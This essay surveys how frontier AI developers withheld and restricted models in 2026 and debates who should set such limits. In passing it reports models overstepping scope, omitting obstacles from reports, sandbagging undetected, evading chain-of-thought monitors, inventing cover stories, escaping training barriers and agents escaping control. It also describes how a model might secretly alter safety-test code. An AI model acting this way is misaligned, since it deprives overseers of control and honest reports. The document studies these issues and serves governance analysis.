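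The change has a reasonable argument behind it. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, customers will get equally dangerous models from less careful companies, and the developer that stopped will have less influence over how the industry behaves. But the new condition removes the pause when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce any adjustment and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

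Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. It delayed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by six weeks for new frontier models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the company described the decision as independent of any security incident. Without the promise, however, outsiders can no longer predict when Anthropic will wait.

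Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. If the level concerns advanced skill in AI research, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. That version added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework five months earlier, so the same test result could lead to a formal review at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

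### When tests cannot rule out a danger

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI hadn't established that Astra could do either, but it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

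Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a 25 per cent success rate on a certain kind of attack and gives the model 20 such tasks. At 95 per cent confidence, nine or more successes would show that the true rate is above the threshold, and one or none would show that it is below. Two to eight successes would be inconclusive. If the developer adds safeguards only after tests have demonstrated the danger, a model that solves eight tasks will not get them, whereas if the developer adds safeguards unless tests have ruled the danger out, even a model that solves only two will.

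The "cannot rule out" rule therefore moves the burden of proof from people who fear the model to the company that wants to release it. It also gives the company a reason to test more, because further testing can free the model from restrictions. If only proof of danger counted, a developer that tested less would be less likely to have to act. In the example, using 200 tasks narrows the inconclusive range of success rates from 10–40 per cent to about 20–30 per cent.

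Anthropic had already reasoned this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections without determining that the model needed them. OpenAI applies the same logic when it monitors models in training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

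A low score on a capability test can rule out a danger only if the model was trying and the testers knew how to draw out its full abilities. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that even skilled testers can't draw out every ability that people online will find after release, so thresholds need a safety margin. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. Nobody has shown that Astra did this unprompted in its capability tests, but the possibility makes low scores less reassuring.

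Precaution also has drawbacks. If no result could rule out a danger, the developer would have to restrict every model, including harmless ones, and legitimate users would lose functions for no benefit. A developer can avoid this by stating in advance what result would be enough to rule the danger out. OpenAI did not do so in its August post.

The rule also covers only whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's own leaders judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

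### Why OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case would set out that explanation in detail. The paper also notes that deployment ranges from API access to publishing the weights. A safety case for API access doesn't carry over to published weights, because the developer can no longer monitor the model once others have downloaded it.

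*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that a system is unable to cause the harm, that outside controls would stop it, and that it would behave well even if it could do harm. Once OpenAI judged Astra's cyber skills Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was unable to cause harm with them. It had to rely on controls and good behaviour, and Astra's reduced monitorability weakens the evidence for both.

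In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal the company called an "aspirational north star". It said that such cases are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

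An aviation engineer can estimate how often a valve fails and how that affects the aircraft, but a language model has no separate part for staying within scope whose failure rate anyone could look up. Its successor a few months later may also fail differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

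The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. A complete safety case for training could therefore leave open whether the finished model should go on sale.

### Four models held back

OpenAI withheld a model long before it had a framework for such decisions. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages while it and outside researchers looked for misuse, then published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

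Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posed a much clearer danger because it had already found thousands of flaws in real software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners and said that, before offering models of this class widely, it wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. In June the company published a joint system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5 went on general sale. Public-sector security teams still needed approval to use Claude Mythos 5.2 in December.

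| Model | Reason | Limit | Stated condition for release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Skill at writing text that could mislead people | Only smaller versions at first | No fixed standard | Full model published in November 2019 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Selected partners only | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Public models of its class, such as Claude Fable 5, from June 2026 |
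| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical cyber skills, and the harm it could do by overstepping | Delayed development, then restricted cyber functions | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently" minimised | Broad release from 3 September, with advanced cyber functions for selected users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Overstepping and poor reporting to users | No release | A "bar" with no published figure | Not released, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

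### How OpenAI came to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI spent August 2026 testing whether its suspicion about Astra was right. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it combined new flaws into working attacks on both.

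On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed there. The post said that such a model could cause severe harm if a malicious person used it to attack others, or if the model itself took actions that nobody had authorised. The second danger also exists inside the company, so OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

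OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more dangerous requests, added filters and monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. At first, only a small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work. Other defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, one of the company's programmes for approved users. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

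The published evidence for these safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In a test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 got past the model's own refusals, though other filters could still have blocked them. The announcement gives no figure for how many would have got past every layer, which is what matters most to a potential victim.

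OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The release was consistent with OpenAI's framework, which allows a Critical model to go on sale if the safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI itself judged whether they were sufficient, and six days after the release it qualified some of the evidence, adding a note to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This is the right way to read results such as those *Path to Astra* had reported from two tests in which the model never tried to break the rules.

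### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI explained its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation, and did not properly tell users what it had done. Jain also mentioned the trade-off between staying within scope and giving up too easily.

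OpenAI did release other 6.1 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card makes the earlier decision harder to interpret. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that it and GPT-6.2 Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work."

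OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2, which reported its work less fully than the model already on sale. Both decisions could be right if GPT-6.1 Astra's reports were much worse than GPT-6.2's. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's results, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or OpenAI lowered it.

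The GPT-6.2 card reports other regressions. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It was also OpenAI's first public model at the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The company strengthened its monitoring and limited the least restricted cyber version to a smaller approved group. Zvi doubted that such measures would be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI itself had already called the loss of monitorability a trend to take seriously, and it continued with this model.

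### Dangerous skill and unreliable conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic held back GPT-2, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra mainly because the models were good at something dangerous, although GPT-6 Astra's possible overstepping also played a part. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. This difference helps explain why the first three models reached some users in a restricted form and GPT-6.1 Astra did not.

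A developer can often restrict a dangerous skill without limiting the rest of a model's work. For example, it can block most requests for attack code, lift the block for customers it has vetted, and still let everyone write reports or plan delivery routes. Overstepping is harder to restrict this way because it can happen in any task that involves tools, and vetting doesn't help because an honest customer's agent may overstep too. OpenAI could have offered GPT-6.1 Astra as a chatbot without tools, but that would have removed most of what made it worth buying.

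The published thresholds also cover dangerous skills better than conduct. The Preparedness Framework defines the capabilities that count as Critical in cybersecurity, but it doesn't limit how often a model may overstep. A model could therefore fall below every threshold and still behave badly as an agent. OpenAI seems to recognise this gap. In August it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, and said it would revise the document to cover training as well as deployment.

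### Does a restricted release teach enough to justify the risk?

Developers often defend restricted release as a way to learn. Laboratory tests can't reproduce all the strange requests, old software and impatient users found in practice. Releasing a model to a small group of customers first will reveal some of the resulting problems before they affect millions of people, and make the model easier to withdraw. OpenAI says its internal use of Astra shaped the safeguards it launched with. It also expected the safeguards to interrupt too much legitimate work at first and planned to adjust them. Adjusting them would be hard without real users, because only they can show which of their tasks the safeguards wrongly block.

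Critics can reply that people get hurt while the developer learns. If a flaw causes harm with probability p in each session, the developer needs about 3/p sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that harm at least once (the rule of three). Those sessions would include about three cases of harm on average, however rare the flaw is.

Developers can learn about small, reversible errors from real use, but they need other evidence about catastrophic ones. Three failed hotel bookings would be acceptable if they exposed a flaw that would otherwise ruin hundreds more, but three attacks on hospitals would not be. Monitoring can reduce the harm, because an action that a monitor stops in time reveals the flaw without hurting anyone. This works only for the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor can detect.

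Who bears the risk also matters. A security company that joins a trial knows that the model is experimental and can prepare for failures, but outsiders can't prepare for its agent breaking into their systems. Selected users are also a poor guide to how the public will behave. A trial with trusted defenders shows whether the model helps them, but not what criminals will attempt once it is on general sale. GPT-2's staged release was more informative in this respect than a closed trial, because anyone could use the smaller versions, including people with bad intentions.

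### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may still use a model internally if it is too risky for customers. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

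The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. That is a lot for one article, but it doesn't show what share of the staff agrees, and no test results accompany the sources' claims. The sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. This claim goes further than OpenAI's published findings, although it fits the decline in monitorability the company has reported for Astra and GPT-6.2. The employees' fear that executives would put profits before safety is harder to check.

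OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins during training and includes its own use of models.

The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named and has since deactivated, played a key role in the attack. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented it. So OpenAI's customers were using models with stronger protections than those in its own tests.

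A model used internally may also have more access than one on sale. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can connect models to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Agents that help with research could do lasting damage. The GPT-6.2 card describes how a model might alter the code or results of safety tests in ways that look like ordinary work. If nobody noticed, OpenAI could rely on the corrupted tests when deciding whether to release the next model.

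OpenAI now treats internal deployment more like a release. Astra had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. But the research stage before that remains risky. On 20 September, a model in training got past its barriers and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would have limited the damage in July only if someone had known to give the order, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents were responsible.

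Outsiders know little about unreleased models because developers normally publish a system card only when they release a model. In August 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model known publicly as "Model 2", a name that doesn't indicate what the model can do or how the company uses it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to some unreleased models.

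If a model can harm people before it is released, deciding on limits at release is too late. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build systems beyond agreed levels of capability. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first level would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The requirement would cover training as well as sale, and would apply to all developers so that a careful company would not fall behind by waiting.

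The proposal needs a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower values are better, and a model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

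## Can a developer's safety reasons be trusted, and who should decide?

Outsiders find it hard to verify most of the reasons developers give for limiting their models. Developers also gain from some of these limits, which makes their word weaker evidence that the limits are needed. A limit can still be right even if the developer has a selfish motive for it.

### Four suspicions about motives

Withholding a model may be a way to advertise it, because people who hear that it is too dangerous to sell may conclude that its maker is ahead of its competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype. His second essay on the subject, published on 30 November, said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own as a security measure, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that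 day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Some investors apparently read the safety essay as news about how good Claude was, which shows how hard it is to separate a warning from an advertisement.

A safety warning can help a developer's sales and still be true. The flaws that Mythos Preview found were real, whether or not they helped Anthropic's reputation. The suspicion that such warnings are marketing also fits some cases poorly. For example, OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra were unlikely to make customers want to use it as an agent.

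A developer could also present a shortage of computing capacity as caution. Very large models are expensive to run, and a company that can't serve everyone might prefer to sell to a few partners at a high price. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published capacity figures that would show whether this was true of Mythos Preview. The form of a limit gives some evidence of the reason for it, because a company short of capacity would ration the whole model or raise its price. OpenAI instead sold GPT-6 Astra widely and blocked its advanced cyber functions, which saves little computing power. The limit on Mythos Preview covered the whole model, so it could reflect either caution or a shortage of capacity. Other limits protect a developer's prices more directly, such as OpenAI's rules against using its models to train rival ones, which help its business whether or not they make anyone safer.

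There is better evidence that developers loosen their limits under competition. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model. In September 2026, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both had also sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets.

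However, both companies have made real sacrifices. Anthropic has delayed pre-training and has been transferring well over 100 technical staff to safety and related work. It says it will extend the delay if it hasn't made enough progress by January. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, as InfoCom reported. But these delays don't show what either company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

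Restricted release can also reserve the strongest tools for the developer and its large partners. Partners get to repair their own software first, and the developer can use the withheld model to build the next one. In a post quoted by L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's leaders argued that the safer future is one where power is "broadly distributed". By that argument, every restricted release has the drawback of concentrating power.

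One reply is that partners who maintain widely used software protect everyone who relies on it, including small firms that will never get access. This justifies choosing partners by how many people rely on their software, not by how much they spend. As for Anthropic's own advantage, the company is testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research that would make its successors more capable. The wait is short, but a company that wanted only to keep the best tools for itself would have no reason to wait.

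### How an outsider can test a limit

Outsiders can't observe a motive, but they can ask questions about the limit:

- Does it cost the developer revenue?
- Has the developer published the evidence for it?
- Does the same standard apply to the developer's own use of the model?
- Did the developer say beforehand what would end the limit?

Lost revenue is useful evidence that a developer's safety reasons are sincere, because a company that only wanted to look careful would choose limits that lost it less revenue. But the loss is hard to measure. A developer with no spare computing capacity loses little by withholding a model, since it couldn't have served many more customers.

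Limits on deployment can also help a developer recruit staff, even when they reduce sales. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He sees this as a way to spread good practice, and it may well be one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise such a practice just to seem like a good fit.

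Asking about internal use helps distinguish danger from marketing. If a model might attack other people's computers, the company that built it also needs protection against that, even if no customer ever uses the model. A condition is harder to relax once the model is finished if the developer stated it beforehand.

| Limit | Cost to the developer | Published evidence | Developer's own use | Condition for lifting it |
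|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview for partners only | General sales, unless capacity was short | Flaws found in real software | Limit covered outside access | Safeguards against the most dangerous outputs, with no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber limits | Delay and interrupted legitimate work | Tests of skills and safeguards | Some internal work paused too | Risk "sufficiently" minimised, with no figure |
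| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | A planned release | No rates reported | Unclear | A "bar" with no figure |
| Anthropic's delayed pre-training | At least six weeks | Reasons, but no results reported | Limit is on the company itself | Enough progress by January, with no figure |

The costs make it unlikely that these limits were only for show. But because no developer gave a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer lifts a limit because the model has become safer or to gain sales.

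### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access to the company could check what the public can't. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model doesn't reveal those procedures.

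Outside evaluators sometimes disagree with the company that gives them access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and it gave METR unpublished material to check the argument. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This was a judgement on the argument, not a finding that the risk was high, but someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that the argument was weak.

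An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months with access like an employee's. Anthropic and Altman had both promised such access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started this work. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed.

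A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators, whose tasks are narrower:

| Evaluator | Task | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
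| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to and can withhold information |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run, narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review the quality of alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and staff |
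| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the evaluators' teams. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk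 back". He may have a grievance, but he knew the arrangements from the inside, and the published terms support his criticism on access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Some of OpenAI's terms are better than the criticism suggests. It may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its staff may publicly describe the limits of their work, so readers can at least learn what the staff could not examine.

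A bigger gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An evaluator could find the alignment tests excellent without learning whether managers acted on the results.

Embedded teams also have a great deal to read. Three outsiders spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. At a minute each, they could have read about 8,600 of the agents' 70,000 messages and files. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*), though he still preferred having the team to not having it. Developers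 also choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them, which only a public rule could prevent.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates some systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit and public benefits), law enforcement, migration, courts, and elections. Companies that supply systems for these uses must manage the risks, keep records, reach a suitable level of accuracy, and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

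The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Until then, someone refused a loan has to rely on older laws, such as the data protection rules on automated decisions. For most of the listed uses, suppliers will check their own compliance. The Act doesn't apply to military systems.

US states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers safety plans and incident reports. By contrast, New York City requires employers that screen job applicants with an automated tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. This requirement is narrow, but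 the audit examines how a particular tool performs in a particular job, which a general report on a model cannot do.

Disclosure laws work only if companies disclose what they really do. In his post on Amodei's essay, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that a company can prepare one document for the law and act on another. He also doubts that any law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

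On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four evaluators, so it may still have had some effect. But OpenAI can say it has met the accord's looser commitment while Altman's promise of employee-like access goes unfulfilled.

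On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure would be more informative with the number of tests and the seriousness of each case, but Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide such details.

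No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

If Bonta wins, a developer that describes its safeguards to the public will have to make sure the description is true, including for models it hasn't released. That would give statements about safety more weight. It could also encourage developers to say less, to avoid making promises they might break. Laws that require disclosure would limit this side effect.

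### Who should set the limits?

The main proposals differ in who decides and in which decisions they can reach:

| Proposal | Who decides | Can it cover training and internal use? | Can it set different limits for different uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | The developer's leaders | If they choose | Yes, through usage policies |
| Rules for each use | Regulators of medicine, credit and so on | Hardly | Yes |
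| Shared industry standards | Developers together, with an unclear role for governments | Yes | Only in general terms |
| Government licensing | A public agency | Yes, if the law says so | Only in general terms |

Developers know their models best and can act within hours, while a regulator may need months. But a developer that sets its own limits is judging its own conduct, and the people its models could harm have no say in the decision. Even Amodei concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

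Sector regulators are better placed to decide whether a system is fit for a particular job. A medical regulator can require a trial with patients and set an acceptable error rate, which no developer's usage policy does. Such a regulator already weighs benefits against harms for other products, and it can hear from patients and doctors. But a general-purpose model can be used in any sector, and some of its dangers fall outside all of them. For example, regulators of medicine or lending would not have been responsible for preventing the attack on Hugging Face.

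OpenAI prefers shared standards. In September it proposed international technical standards that governments could choose to adopt, and said it did not intend them as a system of licensing or mandatory approval before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They asked developers to demonstrate safeguards at each new level of capability, and also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

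Common standards would make it easier for developers to be cautious, but Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. They accepted that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Without an outside authority, that judgement would fall to the companies the standards are meant to restrain, and a company that refused to join could ignore them. Altman also said that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become, but an agreement among developers is a poor way for society to make that decision.

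Amodei's proposals of the same day would give governments much more power, at least over companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News summarises his five principles for a law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally or release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government body or approved third parties would test models and audit developers. Authorities could block a release, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
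- Independent evaluators would get access close to an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, or authorities could stop their training or use.

This differs slightly from licensing, because a developer could proceed unless an authority stopped it, rather than needing permission first. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they complied with the law. He proposes a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is testing on itself, which suggests he does not think Anthropic's voluntary step is enough.

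The main objection to giving governments this power is that they may misuse it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei has no plan for restraining regulators. He also argued that if only companies with large legal teams can handle the rules, the established laboratories could write them and shut others out (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). The second objection is weaker because Amodei's rules would not apply to small companies unless they approached the frontier. The concern about regulators is serious, since a federal judge found in August that the US government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. An administration that could stop a model's training on safety grounds could use that power against a company it disliked. Amodei asks for clear procedures, and a right to a quick court review would help,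 but judges would still have to assess technical evidence that even specialists dispute.

Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. thezvi points out that the major laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, so a duty to test changes little unless someone decides what counts as a pass. Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects stopping development for three reasons: authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes safe AI is possible. Only the first reason would no longer apply if every country stopped together.

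US law could change soon, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Democratic leaders have called for an AI bill but that the White House may not welcome it. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.
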